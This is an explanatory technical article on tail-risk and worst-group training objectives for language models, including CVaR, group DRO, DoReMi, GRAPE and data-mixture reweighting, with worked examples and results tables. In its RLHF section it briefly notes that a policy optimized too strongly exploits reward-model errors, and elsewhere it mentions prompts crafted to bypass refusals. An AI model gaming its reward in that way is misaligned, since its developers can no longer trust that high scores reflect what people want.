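# Tail-risk and worst-group objectives in language model training

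## Average loss, worst cases and worst groups

Tail-risk and worst-group objectives are training goals for machine-learning models that count only, or mainly, the worst outcomes. A tail-risk objective is based on a fixed share of the worst results, such as the most harmful 10% of a model's answers. A worst-group objective is based on whichever group of data or people the model currently serves worst. Both ideas come from finance and operations research, and since about 2019 researchers have tried them on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Ordinary training lowers an average loss or raises an average reward, and an average can look good even when one answer in ten thousand is dangerous or a small group of users gets poor service.

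### How developers make a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a passage $x$, the loss on that passage is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

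A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual remedy. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same loss but uses only examples laid out as a question and a good answer. Next, people compare responses and say which they prefer, and developers fit a second model to these choices. This reward model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number $r(x,y)$, higher for the kind of response that people chose. The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model, or "policy" in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

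$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $D$ and the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which tuning started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some constraint like this is necessary because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly for its score exploits its errors.

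OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers now run many more rounds and add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is right. That stage also maximises expected reward.

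Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured how training on average loss affects a minority of the training text. They trained one small language model on Yelp restaurant reviews and another on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire, then tested both on reviews. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 32 for the first and 43 for the second. The extra data made the model worse at reviews because the average loss depended mostly on the newswire. Averaging can cause a similar problem in fine-tuning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on expected harm and still produce rare, severely harmful outputs, because very safe responses offset them in the average.

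An average can reflect rare harms if the scoring scale is wide enough. A harm of size 10,000 that occurs once in 10,000 responses adds as much to the mean as a harm of size 1 in every response. But few scorers (automatic systems that rate outputs, such as reward models, harm-scoring models and toxicity classifiers) use such a wide scale. If a classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, one appalling response in 10,000 can move the mean by at most 0.0001.

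### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks faced this problem long before language model developers did, because a portfolio with a good average return can still ruin its owner. Their standard measure is value at risk (VaR). For a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst outcomes that matter, VaR is the smallest loss $t$ such that the actual loss exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst $\alpha$-fraction of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made CVaR practical. They count from the other end of the distribution, so their usual levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

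Suppose model A gives ten responses, each with a harm score of 1, and model B gives nine responses with harm 0 and one with harm 10. Both have a mean harm of 1, so training on the mean favors neither. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR counts only the worst of the ten responses, so it is 1 for model A and 10 for model B. Model B's CVaR falls as the tail widens, to 5 at $\alpha = 0.2$, 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the mean of 1 at $\alpha = 1$.

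VaR gets this example backwards. Nine of model B's ten responses have harm 0, so its VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0, against 1 for model A, and it would stay 0 if the tenth response had harm 1,000. VaR locates the edge of the tail and ignores what lies beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev add that VaR is awkward to optimise, because it can have many local minima. For CVaR they proved a formula that avoids the difficulty:

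$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \;=\; \min_{t}\;\Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $(u)_+$ means $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula works because raising $t$ by a little costs that same amount in the first term and saves $P(L>t)/\alpha$ times as much in the second. The two balance when the probability of exceeding $t$ is exactly $\alpha$, which puts $t$ at the VaR. The expression then equals the VaR plus the average amount by which the tail exceeds it, and that is the tail's average. So a training algorithm does not need to know the edge of the tail beforehand. It can treat $t$ as one more parameter and adjust it together with the model.

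For model B at $\alpha = 0.1$, any $t$ between 0 and 10 gives the correct value, $t + 10 \times 0.1 \times (10-t) = 10$. The common shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the VaR gives 1 instead, because the VaR is 0 and so the average includes every response. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, for which the shortcut is correct, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the minimum formula remains valid without that assumption. This matters for language models because many scorers return only a few distinct values, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

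RLHF maximises rewards, so its bad tail is the lower one. With a reward $Z$ in place of the loss, the formula turns over:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \;=\; \max_{\eta}\;\Big\{\, \eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

Liu and colleagues use this form, with a small neural network that predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt. Responses above $\eta$ add nothing to the penalty term, and each response below it is weighted by $1/\alpha$.

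### The same number as a worst reweighting

CVaR has a second reading, which ties it to worst-group training. Take $N$ training examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$, each of which carries the weight $1/N$ in the ordinary average. Let an adversary redistribute the weight so as to make the average as bad as possible, with one restriction: no example's weight may rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The adversary's best move is to load the worst examples up to the limit until the weight runs out. That happens once the worst $\alpha$-fraction carries everything, and the resulting average is the CVaR. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write both readings in one line:

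$$\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;:\; \sum_i q_i = 1,\; 0\le q_i \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha N}\Big\} \;=\; \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i (\ell_i - t)_+\Big\}.$$

The two sides agree because the right-hand expression is an upper bound that the left-hand sum can reach. For any permitted weights $q$ and any $t$, the left-hand sum equals $t + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - t)$. Dropping the negative terms can only increase this. Replacing each remaining $q_i$ by its upper limit can only increase it further, and gives the expression on the right. The two are equal when $t$ is the loss at the edge of the tail and the adversary puts the maximum weight on every loss above $t$ and any remaining weight on losses equal to $t$. For model B, with ten responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit on each weight is 1, so the adversary puts all the weight on the single bad response.

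Training against such an adversary is an instance of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means choosing the model that does best under the worst data distribution in a stated set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. DRO falls between two older traditions. Stochastic programming optimises an average under one distribution and assumes that distribution is correct. Robust optimisation prepares for the single worst event in a set and can be far too cautious, because it treats every event in the set alike. DRO becomes more cautious as the set of distributions grows. The set might hold all distributions with a given mean and variance, or all those within some distance of the observed data; for CVaR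 it holds those that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. According to Kuhn and colleagues, every risk measure that satisfies a short list of consistency conditions (and one technical condition) is a worst-case average over some set of distributions, so minimising such a measure in training is equivalent to training for the worst distribution in that set.

Estimating a tail takes more data than estimating a mean. Suppose that each response from model B has an independent 10% chance of harm 10, and that each training step uses ten responses. With probability 0.35 none of them is bad, so the batch's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ averages about 6.5, although the true value is 10. Levy and colleagues prove that batch estimates of CVaR are too low on average, and they bound the error by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for a batch of $n$. In their experiments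 with linear image classifiers, the error was negligible even for batches of about ten. But if harm occurs once in 10,000 responses, a batch needs about 10,000 responses to contain one case on average.

### Worst groups

CVaR lets the adversary pick any examples, and the hardest examples in a dataset are often mistakes. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and almost absent from the training data. If $\alpha$ is small enough, a tail objective over individual sentences makes the model give the ungrammatical sentence the same probability as the grammatical ones. Oren and colleagues instead let the adversary choose among topics, an approach they call topic CVaR.

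Group DRO generalises the restriction. The designer divides the data into groups beforehand, and the adversary can change only how much weight each group receives. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary can do no better than put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the inner maximum is simply the loss of the worst group.

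If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data and have losses of 2 and 4, the average loss is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.2$ and the worst-group loss is 4. CVaR over groups falls between them. Its adversary can multiply a group's share by at most $1/\alpha$, a rule that *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states for subgroups in general. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the small group's share can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the large group and gives a CVaR of $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.0$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the small group can take all the weight, so CVaR equals the worst-group loss. In practice, the two objectives differ in how they treat very small groups. Group DRO ignores group size, so it can put all the weight on a group with 0.1% of the data, even if that group's high loss comes from a handful of mislabelled examples. CVaR over groups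 at $\alpha = 0.1$ never gives that group more than 1% of the weight.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early test of group DRO on large neural networks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" mostly accompany contradictions in the training data, so a model can score well by relying on them. The researchers divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether such words were present. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, contained pairs in which the second sentence has a negation and follows from the first. When the networks were trained until they fitted their data almost perfectly, group DRO barely helped, with worst-group accuracy of 66.4% compared with 65.7% for training on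 average loss. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

The first of those results occurs because a model with almost no loss on any training example already satisfies both objectives, so the adversary has no high-loss examples to upweight. Worst-group training can change a model only where doing better on one group means doing worse on another. Pretraining usually meets that condition, because no model predicts varied text perfectly, but fine-tuning a large model for many rounds on a small dataset may not.

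### What the worst case ranges over

A worst case is the worst member of some set, and methods with similar names use different sets. The set may consist of groups of training data, such as web text, books and code, or groups of people whose preferences differ. It may also consist of prompts, or of a model's possible responses to one prompt. In adversarial training, it consists of altered versions of an input, such as a prompt with an added phrase that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some methods instead consider small changes to the model's parameters.

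Two different tail measures can both be called CVaR, so they are easy to confuse. The pooled tail consists of the worst outcomes among responses to many different prompts. A per-prompt tail consists of the worst outcomes among many responses to the same prompt, and a method that uses it then averages over prompts. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates the two and objects to the averaging, because a mild tail in one case can offset a severe tail in another. A third option is to average the harm within each prompt and then take the tail over prompts.

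Two hypothetical models each give ten responses to each of ten prompts. The first model's responses to one prompt all have harm 10, and its responses to the other nine prompts all have harm 0. The second model gives one response with harm 10 and nine with harm 0 to every prompt.

| Measure, at α = 0.1 | All harm on one prompt | One bad response to every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 1 | 1 |
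| Pooled tail | 10 | 10 |
| Per-prompt tail, averaged over prompts | 1 | 10 |
| Tail of the prompts' mean harm | 10 | 1 |

The averaged per-prompt tail gives the first model the same score as the plain mean does, so a method built on it puts no extra weight on fixing a prompt that always goes wrong. The pooled tail detects the failures of both models, but scores for different prompts are not always comparable. If every honest answer to a question scores poorly, those answers can fill the pooled tail even though none of them is harmful.

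Liu and colleagues use the per-prompt tail, as does the earlier risk-averse RLHF they build on. They take it over the regularised reward, $G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, which is the reward of a response minus its own share of the KL penalty. With this choice, if a policy could set the probability of every response to every prompt freely, the policy that is best on average would also be best at every risk level. That policy makes $\pi(y|x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and substituting this into $G$ gives the same value for all responses to a given prompt, so the worst tenth is as good as the average. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean than this one. Real networks share their parameters among all prompts and learn from limited samples, and any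 advantage of the risk-averse version has to come from those limits. If the tail were taken over the harm score alone, with the KL penalty kept outside it, the best policy would change with $\alpha$ even without those limits.

The choice of collection therefore determines which failures a method can address. Group DRO over sources of text can improve a model's performance on a neglected source, but it does not directly penalise a vicious reply that appears once in ten thousand ordinary conversations. An objective that targets the tail of replies to each prompt can penalise that reply, provided that training samples it and the scorer recognises it. If every training prompt is innocent, neither method prepares the model for prompts written to provoke harm.

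## Pretraining on more of the data a model learns worst

In 2019, Oren and colleagues found that extra newswire made a small language model worse at restaurant reviews, and they proposed a remedy. They wanted a single model that would predict any reasonably common kind of text in its training corpus well, even if nobody knew beforehand which kind its users would give it. A low CVaR at α = 0.1 would serve this goal, because it guarantees a low average loss on every subset that makes up at least 10% of the corpus, and the reviews made up exactly 10%. But when they applied CVaR to individual sentences, at α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews rose above 80 at every mixing ratio they tried, compared with 43 for ordinary training on the mixture with 10% reviews.

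### Topic CVaR

An adversary that can pick any fifth of the sentences can fill its quota with garbled ones, so Oren and colleagues made it choose among topics instead. They found the topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, and assigned each sentence to one of ten topics. The adversary cannot change which sentences a topic contains, so a garbled sentence matters only through its small contribution to the topic's average.

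The researchers also changed the loss. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. Suppose that a perfect predictor would have a loss of 4.0 per word on news and 3.0 on reviews, and that the current model has 4.1 and 3.8. An adversary that looks at the raw loss puts its weight on news, where the model can gain only 0.1, and neglects reviews, where it can gain 0.8. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from each topic's loss:

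$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q}\; \sum_z q_z\,\big(L_z(\theta) - H_z\big), \qquad 0 \le q_z \le \frac{p_z}{\alpha},\quad \sum_z q_z = 1.$$

Here $p_z$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data, $L_z(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on it, and $H_z$ is its entropy, the loss of a perfect predictor. $H_z$ is unknown, so the researchers estimated it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. A bigram model is a crude predictor, but an error in the estimate is harmless if it is the same for every topic, because adding a constant to all the losses does not change which topic is worst. When the researchers removed this entropy baseline, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which has higher entropy than reviews, and its performance on reviews suffered.

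Training alternates between the adversary and the model. The algorithm keeps a running average of the baselined loss for each topic. At each step, it gives the topic with the highest average the maximum weight $p_z/\alpha$, where $p_z$ is the topic's share of the data, and moves down the ranking until the weights add up to 1. Suppose three topics have 20%, 70% and 10% of the data and running losses of 40, 30 and 60, with α = 0.2. The third topic has the highest loss and receives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The first could receive up to 1 but gets the remaining 0.5, which leaves nothing for the second. The algorithm then samples sentences in the usual way and multiplies each parameter update by the topic's weight divided by its share of the data, which gives factors of 2.5, 0 and 5. Training was unstable at small α. The researchers used α = 0.2 even when reviews made up less than 20% of the data, kept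 every factor at 0.1 or above, and gave recent losses more weight in the running averages.

On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the 11-point increase caused by the newswire. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which was not a source of training text. On a corpus of only restaurant reviews, where no protection was necessary, topic CVaR with α = 0.2 did fairly little harm, raising perplexity by 2 points compared with ordinary training.

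Topic CVaR mostly improved predictions of typical reviews. It gave higher probabilities to stock sentences about food and service ("huge servings, so plenty for leftovers"), while the ordinary model still did better on review sentences about an accident or an address. This is expected, because the objective targets a topic's average loss and gives no extra weight to unusual sentences within the topic. It therefore does little for a strange sentence that appears once in ten thousand.

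### How DoReMi chooses domain weights

Four years later, *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to set domain weights, the shares of pretraining data that come from sources such as web text, books and code. The method, Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, trains a small model against an adversary that weights the domains. It then discards the small model and uses the adversary's weights to pretrain a much larger one. Until then, developers had mostly set domain weights by intuition, or by training many models on different mixtures and comparing their scores on test tasks.

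The researchers first train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters in the main experiments, on the default mixture. They then train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, treating each source as a group. The adversary weights the sources to maximise excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text. Finally, the researchers build a new dataset according to the adversary's weights and train a large model on it with the standard loss.

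Excess loss serves the same purpose as Oren and colleagues' baseline but uses a stronger model than their bigram. It is high on text that the reference model has learned to predict and the proxy has not, which is evidence that the proxy could improve. It is low on text that neither model can predict because it is close to random noise, and on text so simple that both predict it well. Giving both models the same size and architecture keeps their losses on a similar scale.

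At each step of the second stage, the algorithm samples a batch with equal representation of all $k$ sources. It computes the excess loss of every token, replaces negative values by zero, and averages over the tokens of each source to get $\lambda_i$. It then updates the weights:

$$q_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-c)\,\frac{q_i\,e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta\lambda_j}} \;+\; \frac{c}{k}.$$

The step size $\eta$ is 1. The constant $c$, set to 0.001, keeps every source's weight slightly above zero so that the weight can rise again after a run of low excess losses. Finally, the algorithm updates the proxy, scaling each source's contribution by its new weight.

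If three sources each have weight 1/3 and their excess losses are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the exponentials of those losses are about 1.65, 1.11 and 1, which sum to 3.75. Dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, and the correction with $c$ is too small to show at two decimals. If the same excess losses occurred in ten consecutive updates, the first source would have about 98% of the weight. In a real run, the proxy usually improves on a heavily weighted source, so its excess loss falls and weight shifts to other sources. The final domain weights are averages over all training steps (200,000 in the main experiment).

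The optimiser requires negative excess losses to be set to zero, but this clipping changes the quantity used to weight the sources. If the proxy's loss is higher than the reference model's by 1 on half of a source's tokens and lower by 1 on the other half, its average excess loss on that source is 0 before clipping and 0.5 after. A source can therefore gain weight because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if the proxy is no worse on average.

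### Results on The Pile

The main test used The Pile, a public dataset of 22 sources whose compilers had set the proportions by rules of thumb. Xie and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters for the same number of steps, one on the default mixture and one on DoReMi's. On five tasks, mostly factual questions, with one worked example in each prompt, the default model averaged 20.0% accuracy and the DoReMi model 26.6%. The DoReMi model matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, 2.6 times fewer than the full run. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

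In the new mixture, Pile-CC, a collection of general web pages, rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while academic, medical and legal sources almost disappeared. The table shows seven of the 22 sources, and also includes the weights produced when the reference and proxy models had 1 billion parameters. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Source | Default share | Share with 280M proxy | Share with 1B proxy | Log-perplexity of 8B model, default mixture | Log-perplexity of 8B model, 280M-proxy mixture |
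|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 12.0% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5% | 10.2% | 32.9% | 1.66 | 1.36 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5% | 1.1% | 14.6% | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| ArXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.67 | 1.42 |

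Perplexity improved on all 22 sources, even on ArXiv, whose share of the training data had fallen by a factor of 29. This is unusual, because worst-group training usually sacrifices some performance on the majority to help a minority. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples from very predictable sources, gains little from more examples of very unpredictable ones, and learns things from extra text of medium difficulty that also help it on the other sources.

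The DoReMi paper supports the first half of this explanation with a small example. Three sources generate text from a vocabulary of three tokens. The first always produces the same token, the second produces the tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third picks uniformly at random. The model starts out predicting all tokens with equal probability, which is already optimal for the third source, so training on that source only adds sampling noise. DoReMi assigned the sources weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, and the resulting model did better on every source than one trained on equal shares of the three. The example leaves out transfer between sources, so it doesn't support the second half of the explanation.

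Two further experiments at 280 million parameters each removed one of the two terms in the excess loss. Log-perplexity on the worst-predicted source was 2.39 with the default mixture and 2.19 with DoReMi. It rose to 2.66 when the adversary used only the proxy's raw loss, and to 4.27 when it used only the reference model's loss and so favored the easiest sources. Neither variant improved any source. An adversary that upweights the sources with the highest loss can therefore make even the worst source worse, which agrees with what Oren and colleagues found for topics.

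The 1B proxy's weights favor OpenWebText2 over Pile-CC and raise the share of PubMed abstracts, which the 280M proxy had cut to almost nothing. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the search has several local optima. The 8B models' average accuracy did not rise steadily with proxy size. It was 21.1% with a 70M proxy, 22.5% with 150M, 26.6% with 280M and 22.4% with 1B. All four beat the default mixture, but the headline gain of 6.5 points came from the 280M proxy, and the others gained between 1 and 2.5 points.

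The choice of reference model also matters. On a second dataset, GLaM, which has eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as giving every source an equal share. After the researchers trained a new reference model using the source weights from the first round and repeated the search, the mixture matched one that GLaM's developers had tuned on the test tasks.

### The final model minimises an average

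The large model trains without the adversary. It minimises the weighted average loss $\sum_i \bar q_i L_i(\theta)$, where $\bar q_i$ is the averaged weight of source $i$ and stays fixed throughout training. If the model learns one source poorly, the objective does not raise that source's weight. Log-perplexity on the worst source fell from 1.71 to 1.46 in the runs at 8 billion parameters, but the method does not guarantee a similar result for another dataset or model.

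Of the three models that Xie and colleagues compared at 1 billion parameters, the proxy had the highest log-perplexity on the worst source, even though it trains against the adversary throughout. It had 2.11, compared with 1.94 for ordinary training on the default mixture and 1.92 for an ordinary model trained with the proxy's source weights. The proxy was also worse than the default model on all 22 sources. At 280 million parameters, the proxy had 2.33 on the worst source, better than the default model's 2.39 but worse than the 2.19 of the ordinary model trained with its weights. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the proxy uses the weights. It trains on every source equally often and scales the updates, whereas the final model trains on the sources in the new proportions.

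Under strong conditions, ordinary training on the right mixture does solve the worst-group problem. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, prove this for models that can represent any bounded function and that training fits perfectly. In that case, the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter:

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i(f) \;=\; \max_q \min_f \sum_i q_i L_i(f).$$

The right-hand side describes a search for the mixture on which the best possible model has the highest loss. For the standard language-modelling loss and for squared error, the best model for that mixture also has the lowest possible loss on its worst group. The search is also tractable. With the standard loss, it maximises the average uncertainty about the output given the input, which is a concave function of the mixture weights, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

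A real language model does not fit its corpus perfectly, and DoReMi averages a fluctuating series of weights, so its result may not be the hardest mixture. Developers may also not want the theorem's solution. In one of Thudi and Maddison's illustrations, two groups have opposite labels, so whenever the answer for one group is probably "yes", the answer for the other is probably "no". The worst-group optimum is to guess at random for everyone, which treats the groups equally but is useless to both. The theorem also concerns the raw loss, so when text sources differ in difficulty, it has the same problem that Oren and colleagues and DoReMi solved with a baseline.

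Thudi and Maddison compared their method, MixMax, with DoReMi on artificial sequences. They generated strings of up to ten symbols from three random processes with four symbols each, then evaluated the best possible predictor for each method's mixture on the worst of the three processes. MixMax's mixtures performed best, by a wider margin when the processes were less alike. On tabular data, they used boosted decision trees and compared MixMax with balancing the groups. MixMax matched or beat balancing in every setting, and its largest gain in worst-group accuracy was 3.2 points. These experiments are very different from training on web-scale text, but they did measure performance on the worst group, which most later work on pretraining mixtures does not use as its main metric.

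### Successors and comparisons

*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) keeps the adversary but has it choose among target tasks, such as science questions or common-sense reasoning, because a developer usually cares more about what the finished model can do than about how well it predicts each source. During training, GRAPE maintains one set of weights over tasks and another over sources. It shifts the task weights towards the tasks that are improving most slowly, then shifts the source weights towards sources whose text would help those tasks. To find these sources, it checks whether a parameter update that lowers the loss on a source would also lower the loss on the task.

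GRAPE does without a reference model. It measures the progress of task $n$ at step $t$ by the relative fall in its loss,

$$r_n = \frac{\ell_n(\theta_t) - \ell_n(\theta_{t+1})}{\ell_n(\theta_t)}.$$

The division matters for much the same reason as the earlier baselines. If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and another's from 1.0 to 0.95, the first task has made more absolute progress (0.1 against 0.05) but less relative progress (2.5% against 5%). An adversary that used absolute progress would prioritize the second task, although it is easier. Fan and colleagues saw this bias towards easy tasks when they tried using absolute progress.

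In the larger GRAPE experiment, with 0.7 billion parameters and 7.8 billion tokens, average accuracy on six reasoning tasks was 48.1% when every source had an equal share and 49.6% with GRAPE. DoGE, an earlier method that gives all tasks the same weight, reached 48.7%. GRAPE beat equal shares on all six tasks but beat DoGE on only three. The lowest accuracy on any task was 28.1% with equal shares, 26.0% with DoGE and 28.6% with GRAPE. The worst-group objective therefore avoided the loss that optimising an average caused on one task, but it raised the lowest accuracy by only half a point over equal shares. GRAPE also used validation examples from the benchmarks on which the researchers later tested the model, and DoReMi does not have this information.

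The multilingual results look stronger. Fan and colleagues trained on six widely used languages and used eight others as targets, including Turkish, Polish and Ukrainian. GRAPE had lower perplexity than both equal shares and DoGE on all eight. When Ukrainian had a high task weight, the algorithm increased the share of Russian text, although it had no information that the languages were related.

Other successors have dropped the worst-case objective. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models, with 1 million parameters each, on random mixtures of The Pile's sources. They then fitted a regression model to predict, from a mixture, the loss on a chosen target, in their case Pile-CC. They used it to score a huge number of untried mixtures and averaged the 100 best. The method assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays the same as models and datasets grow. In a test with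 64 models of 1 billion parameters each, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They claim that RegMix matches or exceeds DoReMi with a tenth of the computation.

A third group's comparison is less favorable to both RegMix and DoReMi's weights. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) argues that DoReMi's weights oscillate violently throughout training. A pretraining run normally uses each text only once, so a source's excess loss at any step depends on the few examples in the batch, and the exponential update turns that noise into large swings. With 22 sources and batches of 512, DoReMi sees about 23 examples per source at each step. Yuan and colleagues say that the search must therefore process much of the corpus before the average weights stabilize.

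Xie and colleagues had reported steadier weights, which change quickly at first and are fairly stable after 50,000 steps. But they plotted a moving average, which can be stable even when the weights fluctuate from step to step, so the two accounts are compatible. The early phase still affects the final mixture because DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run. Some sources start with very high weights that soon collapse, so a shorter run would produce a noticeably different mixture.

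Yuan and colleagues propose learning a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights, and adjusting it according to performance on a validation set. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 of The Pile's sources and tested them on 13 tasks. They repeated this in a specialised setting restricted to GitHub code and emails from the energy company Enron. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

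| Mixture | General setting | GitHub and Enron setting |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen weights | 45.75 | 37.72 |
| Pile-CC alone | 47.83 | not reported |
| DoReMi | 47.94 | 38.18 |
| RegMix | 48.22 | 33.15 |
| AutoScale (extrapolates scaling laws) | 46.15 | 35.45 |
| MDE (combines models trained on single sources) | 45.47 | 35.72 |
| Yuan and colleagues' Bayesian method | 48.50 | 38.35 |

In the general setting, DoReMi and RegMix are 0.28 points apart, probably too little to rank them. In the specialised setting, DoReMi is 5 points ahead, and RegMix falls below the human-chosen weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute RegMix's result to the assumption that mixtures keep the same ranking as scale increases. This assumption fails on the Enron emails, where some mixtures that looked better on small datasets looked worse on datasets ten times larger. They also estimate that RegMix's search takes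 about 1.5 times as much compute as DoReMi's, whereas RegMix's own paper claimed a tenth. Such ratios depend heavily on the size of the small models and on how long they train. Yuan and colleagues are promoting their own method, so its first place deserves some caution, but they had no obvious reason to favor DoReMi over RegMix.

In the row for Pile-CC alone, a model trained only on general web pages gained 2.08 points over the human-chosen weights, nearly as much as the 2.19 points gained with DoReMi. This suggests that much of DoReMi's benefit on question-answering and reasoning tasks comes from using more web text. The weights in the earlier table are consistent with this, since the two web sources made up 24% of the default mixture, 71% with the 280M proxy and 45% with the 1B proxy. In the RegMix study, Liu and colleagues also found that web text had the strongest positive correlation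 with performance on such tasks, stronger than Wikipedia. More web text does not explain all of DoReMi's results, because it would not by itself improve perplexity on patents and mathematics. But accuracy gains of this kind are weak evidence that worst-case optimisation was responsible for the improvement.

### Toxic text in the mixture

These experiments all measured how well models predict text or perform tasks, so none of them shows that reweighting by excess loss makes harmful output rarer. Oren and colleagues reported perplexity, and Xie and colleagues reported perplexity and accuracy on factual questions and word prediction. The main results from GRAPE and from Yuan and colleagues are also accuracies and losses. Xie and colleagues mention biased output as a danger of large models and suggest that worst-case training could help minority groups, but they did not measure toxicity in their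 models' output.

A low loss on a passage means that the model gives it a high probability, so DoReMi's objective doesn't discourage the model from producing abusive text. If one of the sources were a forum full of abuse, and the proxy model were slow to learn its style, DoReMi would increase the forum's share until the proxy could imitate it better. Excess loss measures how much is left to learn, regardless of whether the model should learn it. In The Pile, abusive passages are scattered through web pages, subtitles and chat logs, so changing the weights of its 22 sources can't single them out. Finer groups could, but Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine groups the adversary may put all its weight on a few worst cases. The sentence-level version of CVaR had this problem in 2019.

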